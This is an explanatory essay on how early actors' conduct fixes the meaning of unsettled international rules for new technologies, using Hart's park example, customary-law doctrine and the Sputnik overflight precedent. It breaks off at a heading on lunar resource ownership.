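# How First Movers Shape the Meaning of Unsettled Rules for New Technologies

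## What is an unsettled rule, and who moves first?

Laws usually predate the technologies they govern. States agreed on rules for the use of force before anyone flew an armed drone, and legislatures passed privacy statutes before social networks existed. A rule is unsettled when it is in force but competent lawyers would defend different readings of how it applies to a new technology. The first mover is the state, company or regulator that acts or states its reading before others have taken a position. That reading sometimes becomes the accepted meaning of the rule.

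Legal philosophy's standard illustration of the problem comes from H.L.A. Hart. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) imagines a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. Hart thought an automobile is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes are harder cases. He called the plain cases the core of the rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra, and he observed that human invention keeps producing new debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle them, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for what follows. The example probably came from a real dispute about an invention. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces it to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a "vehicle" under a federal law against taking stolen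 vehicles across state lines.

If the ban dated from a time when the only traffic was horse-drawn carts, the car, Hart's plain case, would be the doubtful one. Nobody would have had a reason to ask whether the rule covered cars until the first one arrived at the park gate. Its driver could turn around, ask the town council, or drive in. Driving in would amount to an answer, and it would force the park keeper to give one too. If the keeper waved the car through, the next driver could cite that as an example. If the keeper ignored it, people would later argue about what the silence meant.

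A driver who turns around leaves much less evidence than one who drives in, because nobody watching can tell whether that driver read the ban as covering cars or just changed plans. So the early record will tend to favor the permissive reading, for reasons that have little to do with which reading is better.

### Where the doubt comes from

Some doubt comes from vague wording. Suppose the sign banned "noisy" vehicles. No sharp line separates a noisy engine from a quiet one. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) defines vagueness by this lack of a sharp boundary and argues that vague words support opposed readings equally well. A driver with a soft engine could reasonably claim that the rule allows the vehicle, and the keeper could reasonably claim that the rule bans it.

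General wording causes a different problem when it is applied to something new. A car is a type of vehicle, so a rule about "vehicles" covers cars even though its drafters never thought of them. Canfil argues that breadth leads readers to include the new thing, which means reading a prohibition more strictly. An experiment with 450 legal professionals supports this distinction between broad and vague wording. A single word can be both, since "vehicle" clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates.

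Even when a rule's wording clearly covers something, people may still dispute whether the rule applies. Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the original exchange, asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer explains, Fuller's point was that nobody can tell whether the ban applies to the truck without knowing what the ban is for. A first mover who concedes that the wording covers its machine can therefore fall back on arguing that the machine does none of the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Opponents can also appeal to the rule's purpose when a device falls outside the wording but endangers strollers just as much.

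Other cases are true gaps, where no existing rule covers the conduct. The vehicle ban, for example, does not apply to a man who stands outside the railings and watches visitors through a telescope. International lawyers have a default for such cases, the Lotus principle, under which anything the law does not prohibit is permitted. It is named after a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. Canfil calls the resulting system "gapless" because every act is either prohibited or permitted.

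That default gives states a reason to dispute whether a gap exists. A state that already has the technology gains if others agree that no rule applies, because it can go ahead while its rivals try to negotiate a new treaty. States without the technology would rather apply an old prohibition, so that they can allege a violation. Lawyers use the term "Step-Zero question" for whether existing law applies at all. A true gap is not an unsettled rule, because there is no rule to interpret. But the parties seldom agree that there is a gap, and "nothing covers this" is usually one of the competing readings.

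New technology is only one cause of uncertainty in the law of war and security. A workshop report published by Just Security, an online forum on national security law, also describes disputes over whether a supposed rule binds anyone, and over which of two valid bodies of law, such as the law of armed conflict and human rights law, governs a situation. Some ambiguity is deliberate. Drafters may have preferred a flexible standard, wanted to leave discretion to national authorities, or failed to agree on anything firmer. According to the report, deliberate ambiguity is likely to be especially hard to clear up, because the states concerned preferred it. It is also harder to accuse a first mover of breaking a rule that the drafters chose to leave ambiguous.

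### How conduct counts as evidence of law

The park has a council, and ultimately courts, to settle what its rule means. States can usually be brought before an international court only if they have consented, so their own conduct and reactions do much to settle what a rule means. Conduct plays a different role in each of the two main forms of international law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and arises from general state practice accepted as legally required or permitted. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on how to use conduct as evidence for both forms.

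Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), interpreters begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3)(b), they must also take account of subsequent practice, meaning conduct in applying the treaty after its conclusion that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation." The parties must have taken a position on what the treaty means, so a temporary practical arrangement does not qualify. Conduct that does not establish agreement, such as the practice of one party alone, can serve only as a supplementary aid to interpretation under Article 32. A first mover therefore cannot set a treaty's meaning without the agreement of the other parties, although they need not all act.

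Sometimes their silence counts as consent because the situation called for a protest and none came. This is called acquiescence, and the International Court of Justice applied it in 1962 in the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, between Cambodia and Thailand. Silence also counted against Argentina in its arbitration with Chile over the Beagle Channel. Chile had openly exercised jurisdiction over disputed islands, and Argentina knew and did not object. The tribunal inferred that Chile's acts tended to confirm Chile's reading of their 1881 boundary treaty. Argentina had published maps showing its own view, but the tribunal held that maps alone did not excuse it from reacting.

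Tribunals do not readily treat silence as acceptance, according to the International Law Commission. The World Trade Organization's appeals body, for example, refused to treat mere access to a published court judgment as acceptance of what the judgment said. With a new technology, a government may also not understand what it is being silent about.

Custom has two elements, and the Commission requires separate evidence for each. The first is state practice, meaning what states do and say that counts as evidence of international law, such as troop movements, weapons deployments, statutes, court decisions and diplomatic protests. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old, so custom about a new technology could in principle form within a few years. Inaction counts only if it is deliberate and, as with the driver who turned around at the gate, we cannot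 simply assume that it was.

The other element is opinio juris, a state's belief, shown in words or conduct, that a practice is a matter of law. A state that leaves a new weapon in storage because it jams has not shown this belief. A state that clearly objects while a custom is forming, and keeps objecting, can generally avoid being bound by the rule.

In *The Illusion of Gold-Digging*, the legal philosopher Pauline Westerman (2024) argues that lawyers select what counts as state practice using legal concepts they already hold, rather than simply collecting and counting it, and that opinio juris supplies those concepts. A list of cars entering the park is evidence about the vehicle ban only to someone who already suspects that a car might be a vehicle. If Westerman is right, a first mover that describes its own conduct in legal terms early on may influence which later events people put in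 the same category.

### Who can move first

A state that acts is the obvious first mover, because its operations count as state practice. Its lawyers may move before its forces do. The International Law Commission lists government legal opinions as evidence of opinio juris, so a memo explaining why an operation is lawful can matter as much as the operation. But the Commission also holds that practice cannot contribute to custom until other states know of it, and the same logic would seem to apply to a secret memo. A government can follow such a memo for years before the memo has any value as evidence of what states in general accept.

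Companies often reach a new technology before any government. The Commission says their conduct is "neither creative nor expressive of customary international law," but it matters indirectly when states endorse it or react to it. Regulators are organs of the state, and the Commission counts their administrative guidance to the private sector as state conduct. If a regulator copies an industry's habits into a guidance note, the note can count as state practice even though the habits could not. Companies have more influence within a single country, because domestic regulators and courts can adopt their reading of a rule directly.

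Expert groups write manuals, which are a form of soft law. Soft law texts create no binding obligations but set out how their authors think the law applies or should apply. Just Security's examples are the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations and the International Committee of the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians count as taking a direct part in hostilities. In the Commission's view, Red Cross statements and publications may influence state practice or help identify it, but they are not themselves practice.

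Informal texts have multiplied partly because treaties are hard to agree on. *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022) argues that new treaties on military technology are unlikely, largely because the technology is unevenly distributed among states, which gives them different interests. States and non-state groups instead promote their own readings of existing treaties and customary law. The article adds that this is also harder than usual for new technologies, because accurate information is scarce and nobody is sure how militaries will use them. An expert group may therefore promote a reading without knowing whom it will help.

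In other cases, too, someone other than the first mover can benefit. The bus company gets the route after the first driver has risked the fine. A state that reads a prohibition narrowly to give itself more freedom also gives that reading to its rivals, who will use it once they have the same technology. First movers can also err toward caution. Just Security notes that uncertainty may lead risk-averse actors to do more than the law requires, which benefits the people the rule protects.

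### When early practice fixes a meaning

An early reading can have one of three outcomes. It is *accepted* when later actors, including some with a reason to resist it, treat it as the rule's meaning. It *stays disputed* when actors with a stake in the matter keep stating or acting on a rival reading. It is *reversed* when a court, legislature, regulator or group of treaty parties replaces it, or when its supporters give it up.

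Each label is accurate only as of a particular date. Treaty parties can replace one agreed reading with another. The International Law Commission also notes that when a party openly disavows a common understanding, later practice counts for much less, while earlier practice keeps its significance.

A reading of a rule is entrenched once it has become hard to reverse, even if it is legally wrong or still disputed. An accepted reading that would be easy to change is not entrenched. Suppose the town has paved the paths and built a garage beside the bandstand. If a judge then rules that cars were vehicles all along, the ruling may be correct but will still be expensive to carry out.

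The first person to drive a car into a park fixed the meaning of "vehicle" in the park's rules only if a rival reading was available at the time, others later adopted the driver's reading, and they did so partly because of the early practice. A park full of cars is not enough to show this. If no competent lawyer would have argued for keeping the first car out, the driver only illustrated a meaning the rule already had.

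The causal condition is the hardest to show, even though early practice need not be the only cause. If the next town had no early driver, and its council still admitted cars that same year because half the voters had bought one, the first driver may have changed nothing. Shared interests, pressure from a powerful state or the breadth of the rule's wording could each lead later actors to the same reading without precedent. The evidence is better when later actors cite the early conduct, when they change position after learning of it, or when comparable places without it went the other way. For example, a keeper's logbook entry that reads "admitted, same as the doctor's car in May" is better evidence of the early practice's influence than ten years of full parking spaces.

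## How does early practice become the accepted meaning?

A first mover's reading of a rule becomes the accepted meaning only if other states adopt it, or at least stop resisting it, and their reasons may have little to do with law. It still makes sense to start with the law, because lawyers have worked out in some detail when conduct counts toward a rule's meaning, and most early practice doesn't meet their criteria.

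### The legal route

Lawyers disagree about how long custom takes to form. *Customary International Law as a Dynamic Process* (Lepard, 2022) describes traditionalists who expect both state practice and opinio juris to persist for a long time. The long wait gives customary rules their permanence and makes them hard to change. If the traditionalists are right, a first mover cannot create custom before other governments have had years to notice and object.

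Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, raised the opposite possibility in 1965, when he asked whether the United Nations General Assembly's resolutions on outer space, passed in the years after Sputnik, could create "instant" custom. In Cheng's account, custom becomes law through opinio juris, the belief of states that a rule is legally binding, and practice is only evidence of that belief. If states openly declare the same legal belief, for instance by voting for a resolution, the rule can become law before any practice builds up. A first mover would then only need to persuade other states to vote for a text containing its reading, provided that they meant the text as a statement of law and not as a political wish.

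The International Law Commission took a position between these two in its 2018 conclusions. Custom can form quickly, as it sometimes has in space law and the law of the sea, but some time must pass, and "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'." If states believe something is law but do not practice it, their belief is only an aspiration. A General Assembly resolution cannot create custom by itself, although it can be evidence of what states believe. The Commission's conclusions are not binding. In its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the UN General Assembly only took note of them and encouraged people to circulate them.

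In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice addressed whose practice is needed for custom to form quickly. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that one treaty's method for dividing up the seabed had become custom, so that it bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The Court rejected this argument but accepted that custom can form quickly if practice is "both extensive and virtually uniform" and includes that of states "whose interests are specially affected."

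A first mover can argue that the few states with the technology are the specially affected ones, so their practice should be enough to form a custom if they all behave alike. The International Law Commission supports part of this. It calls participation by specially affected states indispensable, and it allows that a fairly small number of states might suffice if the inaction of the others also shows acceptance. But the Commission adds that "specially affected" does not refer to power. For a rule on foreign investment, it would look at the countries that receive the capital as well as those that export it. By the same reasoning, a state under the flight path of foreign drones is as specially affected as the state that flies them, and its protests can stop a custom from forming.

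Whether a practice becomes accepted therefore depends largely on whether the affected states stay silent. Silence can count as acceptance when the practice called for a protest, which it usually does if it harms the silent state's interests. For custom, that state must also have had the time and ability to respond. The approach to treaties is similar. In the *Virginia G* case (2014), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide whether coastal states may regulate the refueling of foreign fishing vessels in their exclusive economic zones, as Guinea-Bissau did. The Tribunal took into account that several other states had comparable laws, that no one had manifestly objected, and that ships generally complied.

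Practice under a treaty can shift its accepted meaning away from its text. The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation does not appear to require charter flights to get permission before landing en route. States demanded permission anyway, and over time they generally came to accept that the treaty requires it.

Nuclear weapons raised a harder question about an older phrase, because several treaties ban "poison or poisoned weapons" and radiation arguably poisons people. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the parties had in practice applied the phrase to weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had not treated it as covering nuclear weapons. This reading suited the states that had built nuclear weapons first. It is hard to know how much their conduct mattered, though, because the Court also thought this was the ordinary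 meaning of the words, so practice may only have confirmed a reading that would have prevailed anyway.

The International Law Commission sets some limits on this process. Interpreters should presume that the parties mean to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and practice counts for less when it is unclear, unspecific or unrepeated. But once the parties agree on a reading, good faith normally prevents any one of them from simply disavowing it, so a government that lets an early reading pass as a small concession may be unable to withdraw it later.

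Openly defying a rule is a poor way to change it, and making excuses for a breach usually strengthens the rule. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception within that rule, whether or not the exception applies. A careful first mover can still use this by affirming the rule at every opportunity while arguing for a wider exception.

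### Why objecting is expensive

An early reading can win even if it meets none of these legal conditions, because it is harder to resist once someone has acted on it. The driver of the first car has to persuade the council before entering the park, but once the car is parked there, the council has to have it towed. The same shift happens once a satellite is in orbit, or once a company has built its products around one reading of a privacy statute. The first mover no longer needs anyone's agreement, and objectors have to spend money, lose diplomatic goodwill or give up services to change the situation.

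The shift is largest when the act is hard to undo and the harm to each objector is small. Embassy cars are a minor example. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects them from search, requisition, attachment and execution. The International Law Commission notes that states usually protest when police stop and search these cars, but generally accept that police may tow them for illegal parking. Presumably states consider towing too minor to justify a diplomatic dispute. The first mover gains much less from a completed act if a court can quickly order its reversal or if the objectors can easily retaliate.

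The advantage can also carry over into later disputes. Zimmermann (2025), in *Self-Presentation in International Law*, points out that international law distributes long-term gains and losses, so interpreters compete over what it means. For example, Western states usually benefit from strong readings of intellectual property rules, and states in the Global South tend to lose. An interpreter whose reading becomes dominant can "lock in gains" and start the next dispute from a better position than the losers.

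Some states follow a first mover because they need a common reading and only one is available. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people who have to match each other's choices without talking tend to pick whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. The first published reading of a rule often stands out because nobody else has written one down. Courts can do something similar. In 1960 the International Court of Justice had to decide which countries were the "largest ship-owning nations" under a maritime treaty. It could have counted the tonnage registered in each country or the tonnage owned by its nationals. No relevant practice existed under the article itself, so the Court adopted registered tonnage, which states were already using to apply other parts of the treaty.

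A focal point works best when states care more about having one answer than about which answer it is, as is plausibly the case with air traffic procedures. If one group of states expects to use a weapon and another expects to be its target, publishing first will do little to bring them together. A rival text that appears at almost the same time also weakens the first text's influence, because states then have two obvious options.

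These accounts don't require anyone to believe that the first mover is legally right. Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, go further and reject opinio juris as an explanation of custom. They use simple game theory to argue that states follow customary norms out of self-interest, not a sense of legal or moral obligation. If so, an early reading should last only as long as enough states find it useful. That seems too strong for treaties, where governments sometimes put up with an inconvenient reading because they once agreed to it, but it is a good reason not to infer from a widespread practice that states believe it is legally right.

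### The precedent a state sets against itself

A would-be first mover may hold back because it does not want others to copy it. Verdier and Voeten (2014), in *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, think this worry explains much of why states obey custom. In their view, custom's legal and institutional features make it hard to enforce through reciprocity, retaliation or damage to a violator's reputation. But a state that breaks a customary rule also sets a precedent, which may weaken a rule it wants to keep. Their test case, in *How Does Customary International Law Change?*, is state immunity, the rule that shields a state from lawsuits in other states' courts. A government that would like its own courts to hear a lawsuit against a rival state has to consider that it may then be sued abroad.

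Meyer (2015), in *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?*, stresses that this restrains a government only if it values the rule and expects its own breach to erode it. The government must also care about the future. Ohlin (2015), in *Precedent and Custom*, observes that a short-sighted state will take the immediate benefit and ignore the later burden.

Unsettled rules weaken the restraint because a government can tell itself that it is not breaking them. If it wants the looser reading to be permanent, it even benefits from the precedent. A government that expects to be the only user of a technology for twenty years may not worry much about rivals using the same argument. The restraint should be strongest when rivals are close behind and the technology would hurt the first mover as much as anyone. In that case, it would help to convince the first mover that rivals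 will soon imitate it, which can be done without convincing it that its reading is wrong.

### An illustration with ten states

Because states watch one another, a small difference in one government's attitude can change the outcome for all of them. Suppose that each of ten states will accept the first mover's reading once a certain number of other states, its threshold, have accepted it. State A, the first mover, has a threshold of 0, B has a threshold of 1, C has 2, and so on up to J, which has 9. When A acts on its reading, B accepts it, then C does, and so on until all ten states have accepted it.

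If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, A still acts, but B and C each wait for a second state to act. The rest need at least three, so acceptance stops at A. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but one state accepts the reading instead of ten. Nine of the ten governments are identical in the two cases, yet someone who saw only the results would probably say that the first group shared a legal conviction and the second rejected an eccentric claim. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots, using the example of a crowd of a hundred people.

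In this model, an early objection has more effect than a late one because it removes an acceptance that the next state was waiting for. If F's threshold goes up by one instead of B's, five states accept before the process stops. If J's goes up instead, the other nine still accept. If B becomes more reluctant only after all ten have accepted, nothing changes, because B now sees nine other states accepting and needs only two.

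It is also fragile. If A wins over any one other state, perhaps by offering J a share of the technology, B and C will each see two acceptances and join, and everyone else will follow. B's reluctance has delayed this outcome, but to prevent it, B must also keep A from winning over the others one by one.

B also has to speak up. If it says nothing and C takes its silence for acceptance, C counts two states and joins, and the process continues until the practice becomes the accepted meaning, for B as well. But a government that follows the legal tests for silence will not count B as a supporter unless B knew what A was doing and had good reason to react.

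The model gives every state the same weight, whereas a real government may care about two allies and ignore everyone else. It also leaves out governments that would be less willing to accept a reading because a rival had accepted it. There is only one reading, nobody withdraws, and no court steps in. The quality of the legal argument makes no difference, and "acceptance" could mean anything from sincere agreement to indifference. Nobody can observe real thresholds, possibly not even the governments that have them, so nobody can tell in advance which state is B. This gives objectors a reason to speak early and together, since any one of them might be the state whose agreement would have led the others to accept.

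### Reputation

A government's threshold depends partly on how it wants to look. Zimmermann's main example is Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser in 2010. Koh had to give an opinion on whether the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major human rights treaty, applies to what a state does abroad. The treaty requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction." If the "and" means that both conditions must hold, the treaty does not apply to US operations overseas, but it can if either condition is enough.

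Koh examined the wording, context, purpose, negotiating history and later practice and did not find a single correct answer. He then argued that accepting some application abroad would have "a salutary effect on our international reputation." He therefore used reputation as a reason to choose between readings that the legal materials left open.

Concern for its reputation can hold a state to an interpretation it has already chosen. A state that wants other governments to see it as a defender of human rights has to read human rights treaties generously for years, and an opportunistic change would disappoint those governments. Zimmermann adds that states seeking approval from the same audience often converge on the same readings. Since a rule applies equally to every party, other states can also infer from a state's reading how it will judge their conduct as well as its own. A government that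 reads a limit loosely when it is the only user of a technology will look foolish if it reads the limit strictly once its rivals catch up.

How much reputation restrains a first mover depends on the audience. Some governments want to be known as tough, and a permissive reading may improve their standing with the people they care about. The United States long opposed applying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights abroad, and the dispute remains open even though the UN Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice favor the wider reading. Governments also say things in public that they do not believe, so a government can state a respectable legal position and act quite differently. Reputation will do little to restrain a first mover if nobody can see what it does.

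### Facts that only the user has

The operators of a new technology usually know far more about it than anyone else. This matters because applying a rule requires facts as well as an interpretation of the rule. To judge whether an attack was likely to harm too many civilians, for example, one needs to know what the operators could see, their equipment's error rate, and what else they could have done.

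An objector without the records has to argue from hypothetical cases, while the operator can choose which real cases to cite in reply. Other governments have no competing account, so they may adopt the operator's description of what the technology does, and the operator's legal reading tends to fit that description closely. If an operator describes its system as "a precision weapon with a human in charge," anyone who repeats the phrase has already conceded most of what a critic would dispute.

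Later evidence may not easily dislodge such a description. Westerman contrasts legal concepts with scientific hypotheses. If biologists think that violet flowers attract more butterflies than red ones, a species that prefers red counts against their hypothesis. But lawyers who find a document that meets only half the conditions for a contract conclude that it is not a proper contract, and keep their idea of a contract unchanged. In the same way, people may see an accident with a "precision weapon" as a malfunction rather than a reason to stop calling the weapon precise.

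However, hidden conduct does not count toward custom, so a first-mover government that wants its conduct to serve as precedent has to reveal some of it. Its best option may be to disclose enough to claim a consistent practice but not enough for anyone to check whether the practice is as careful as the government claims. Leaks, public inquiries and independent tests can undermine this strategy, and so can a rival that acquires the same technology and learns how it behaves.

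### Habits that nobody defends as law

Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, argues that conduct can shape expectations even when nobody offers a legal reading. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) separates the international legal order from a wider normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, resolutions, established custom and other formal standards. The normative order also includes the interpretations and practices that states accept in relation to those standards, and unspoken ideas about what is appropriate. Some of the practices that contribute to it are public arguments, such as governments' self-defense claims for drone strikes. Others are habits of design and operation that outsiders rarely see.

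These habits become norms gradually. Engineers and crews adopt a procedure because it is efficient, and as they repeat it and others copy it, it becomes the normal way to do the job. People then start to treat the normal way as the appropriate way, so when someone asks what the standard should be, the existing procedure is the obvious benchmark. Bode thinks a practice carries more weight when many actors follow it, and that it also matters who those actors are.

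The best-developed example is air defense. Bode drew on a catalog of automated and autonomous features in 28 air defense systems, and on a closer study of four systems involved in well-known shootdowns of civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, and at least 89 states now operate them. Over that time, human operators went from actively controlling the system to supervising it. They often formally kept the final decision but lost much of their awareness of the situation and their understanding of how the system picked its targets. Governments did not negotiate this change, yet when they later discussed autonomous weapons, some cited existing systems as the gold standard of human control.

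This is good evidence that the operator's role shrank, but weaker evidence that repetition made the smaller role seem acceptable. Incoming missiles leave very little time to think, so 89 militaries might have reached the same arrangement separately because they faced the same problem. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for later designers or officials who cited earlier systems as their reason, or for militaries that copied the arrangement in slower weapons that didn't need the speed.

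An international lawyer has a more basic objection to nearly everything since the discussion of custom and treaties. Strategy, reputation, secrecy and habit may explain why states behave alike, but custom requires a general practice that states accept as law, and a treaty reading requires the parties' agreement. The International Law Commission gives the example of red carpets for visiting heads of state, which governments routinely roll out without thinking they have a legal duty to do so. On this view, a rule doesn't change just because many states copy a first mover, though it would change if they later accepted the practice as law.

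Bode concedes that the practices in question are not uniform or widespread enough to be custom, and that states have not consistently stated a legal belief about them. But these operational habits might still eventually change how states understand core provisions of the law of armed conflict. Or they might continue alongside the law, which would stay technically intact but lose its importance. In that second case, a lawyer who checked the treaties and looked for custom would correctly report that the law had not changed, even though it no longer constrained anyone as it once had.

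The reply works as a claim about effects, and the lawyer's test cannot refute it because that test only detects changes in the law. But the reply also makes Bode's theory harder to check. If norms can change while the law stays the same, almost any repeated conduct could count as a new norm. Training manuals, procurement requirements and disciplinary records would help identify real norms, since they show what an organization expects of its people and what it treats as a mistake. The air defense case is further complicated because, as Bode acknowledges, no provision of the law of armed conflict says that humans must control weapons. That requirement comes from the spirit of the law, not its text, so the habit settled what an assumption meant in practice rather than displacing a competing reading of a text.

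Even so, the practice is hard to reverse. A court could decide that the law requires more human control than these systems allow, but at least 89 states would then have to retrain their crews and rebuild or retire their equipment.

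## How did early space missions shape space law?

Early space missions raised two questions that existing law did not clearly answer. The first was whether a satellite needs permission to pass over a foreign country. A Soviet launch helped governments settle it within about ten years. The second, whether a company can own what it digs out of the Moon, is still open. The United States has promoted its answer since 2015 through a statute, purchase contracts and a declaration that 78 countries have signed.

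### Satellites over foreign territory

Conventions signed in Paris in 1919 and Chicago in 1944 recognized each state's exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Delbert Terrill points out in his history of the US Air Force's role in space law (Air University, 1999) that neither convention defined where airspace ended. A lawyer could therefore argue that sovereignty extended upward without limit, so a satellite needed permission from every country it passed over. Another could argue that airspace ended where the air became too thin to hold up an aircraft, and that a satellite above that height was as free as a ship on the high seas.

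Academics wanted states to settle the upper limit of sovereignty by treaty before anything flew in space. John Cobb Cooper, a law professor who had served in the US delegation in Chicago, started much of the debate with a 1951 article on high-altitude flight. Prince Welf Heinrich of Hanover, of the German Society for Space Flight, argued that states could not police outer space even if they declared it theirs. He thought sovereignty should have a limit and that states should agree on it.

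The US government preferred to wait, and it opposed several attempts to negotiate a space convention at the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel. According to Terrill, the Air Force had argued that the law should develop from space operations and the customs they produced rather than from jurists' theories.

President Dwight Eisenhower feared a surprise nuclear attack, and Soviet secrecy meant that he might get no warning of one. Satellites with cameras could provide it, as long as other governments did not treat their flights as trespassing. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) describes how his advisers planned to prevent that. In early 1955, a panel of scientists studying surprise attack recommended a small scientific satellite, which would fly far above national airspace and establish "freedom of space" for later military satellites. The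 International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program due to run from July 1957 to December 1958, offered a suitable occasion. In May 1955, the National Security Council endorsed a plan of this kind from Donald Quarles, a senior Defense Department official, and Eisenhower approved it the next day.

The White House presented the satellite as a contribution to world science and avoided linking it to missiles. In 1956 the administration barred officials from discussing space flight publicly because it did not want to provoke an international debate about freedom of space. Hall calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse." The plan would work best if other governments did not think hard about the legal question until a satellite was in orbit.

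The United States got a very different response at lower altitudes, where nobody doubted that the law required permission. In early 1956 it released several hundred camera-carrying balloons to drift across the Soviet Union and described them as weather research. The Soviet government protested, and Eisenhower ended the program. That July, U-2 spy planes began crossing Soviet territory at about 70,000 feet, well above the reach of Soviet fighters, and the Soviet government protested again. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and a Soviet court later convicted its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, of espionage.

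By then U-2s had made about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union, but this had not made such flights any more lawful. The United States had kept them secret and, when one was lost, put out another story about weather research. It never claimed a legal right that other states could accept, and the Soviet Union had objected from the start.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. According to NASA, the satellite had passed over the United States twice, undetected, before Radio Moscow announced the launch. The Soviet Union had asked nobody's permission, and *One Small Ball in the Air*, a history of the weeks after the launch, records that no government protested. On October 8, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally," by establishing the freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days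 later, Quarles told the National Security Council that Sputnik had flown over practically every country and that nobody had protested so far.

Sputnik's first two passes could not count as precedent because other governments did not know about them. After the announcement, anyone with a suitable radio receiver could hear the satellite go by, so governments' silence became better evidence of acceptance. It was still hard to say what they had accepted. Both superpowers had announced their satellite plans in 1955 as part of a scientific program, and a government might have been willing to let a scientific satellite pass but not a military one. It might also have seen little point in protesting about an object that nobody could bring down.

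### Did Washington let Moscow go first?

Some evidence fits the popular story that the Eisenhower administration deliberately let the Soviet Union launch first, so that Moscow would set the precedent and be unable to complain about American satellites later. In September 1956 a US Army rocket, the Jupiter-C, came close to orbital speed. Its upper stage was inactive because the Pentagon had not authorized the Army to launch a satellite. At the meeting on October 8, Quarles said that an Army rocket could have launched one a year or more earlier. The CIA had told Quarles in July 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year, and the administration did not start a crash program in response. The foreword to the Air University history describes a "lack of concern about being first in space" so long as everyone accepted free passage.

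But there were other reasons for the delay. Quarles explained at the same meeting that keeping the satellite separate from military rockets stressed its peaceful character and kept foreign scientists away from missile hardware. Long-range missiles also had priority over both the scientific and military satellite programs. The policy that Eisenhower approved in 1955 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever nation launched first, which suggests that the United States did not plan to come second. The policy also relied on an American satellite to set the precedent, and waiting for a Soviet one would have meant depending on a rival's schedule.

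The records support a weaker version of the story, in which Eisenhower's advisers did not hurry because they cared more about the precedent than about who set it. They also badly underestimated how the public would react to Sputnik. Quarles's remark sounds more like relief at a lucky result than satisfaction that a plan had worked.

### From passing over to taking pictures

Sputnik carried no camera, so a government could accept its flight and still object to a spy satellite. The administration tried to make such objections harder. On October 16, 1957, Quarles told Air Force officers to stop planning for satellites that would carry nuclear weapons. Two generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, objected that the Soviet Union might build them anyway, but he would not change his mind. The following year the Pentagon's research agency ordered the Air Force to stop calling its reconnaissance satellite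 a "Weapon System," partly to blunt diplomatic protests. Hall adds that the administration allowed studies of orbital bombers and satellite interceptors but not the weapons themselves, which could have threatened the precedent of free passage. The United States expected to need that precedent for its reconnaissance satellites.

In 1959 a temporary UN committee on outer space gave that reading its first international support. It observed that since the International Geophysical Year, countries had acted as though satellites could fly over any territory, and that this practice might have begun a generally accepted rule. The committee limited its comments to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union, one of only two countries that had launched satellites, boycotted its meetings.

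The United States recovered its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down Powers's U-2 spy plane. The Soviet government argued that spying from orbit was as unlawful as spying from the air, and in 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare satellite spying incompatible with the peaceful conquest of space. By then the Soviet Union was launching its own photographic satellites. It dropped the demand in 1963, and that December the General Assembly unanimously declared that all states were free to explore and use outer space.

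The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made that principle binding law. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not mention cameras. In 1972 the superpowers went further and agreed by treaty not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance with arms control agreements. Ten years earlier, the Soviet Union had called spy satellites illegal.

By 1976, the status of satellites was settled enough to withstand a challenge. Seven countries on the equator, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed sovereignty over the orbit 22,300 miles above them, where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. The United States and others opposed the claim, and it never became accepted law. States have still not agreed where airspace ends, although lawyers in the 1950s thought they would have to settle that boundary before the status of satellites. The "definition and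 delimitation of outer space" was still on the agenda in April 2026, according to the transcripts of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

Overflight meets the conditions for saying that a first mover fixed the meaning of a rule. Competent lawyers had a rival reading available, other states adopted the permissive one, and the UN committee cited early practice when it described the emerging rule. But the two superpowers would probably have arrived at free passage anyway. An orbiting satellite cannot steer around countries, so requiring permission from each one would have made satellites nearly impossible to use, and both superpowers wanted to use them. Sputnik made free passage faster and easier to establish because the Soviet Union, the government most likely to protest, had set the precedent. If an American satellite had crossed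 the Soviet Union first, a year after the balloons and the first U-2 flights, Moscow might well have treated it as one more intrusion.

### Who owns what comes out of the Moon?

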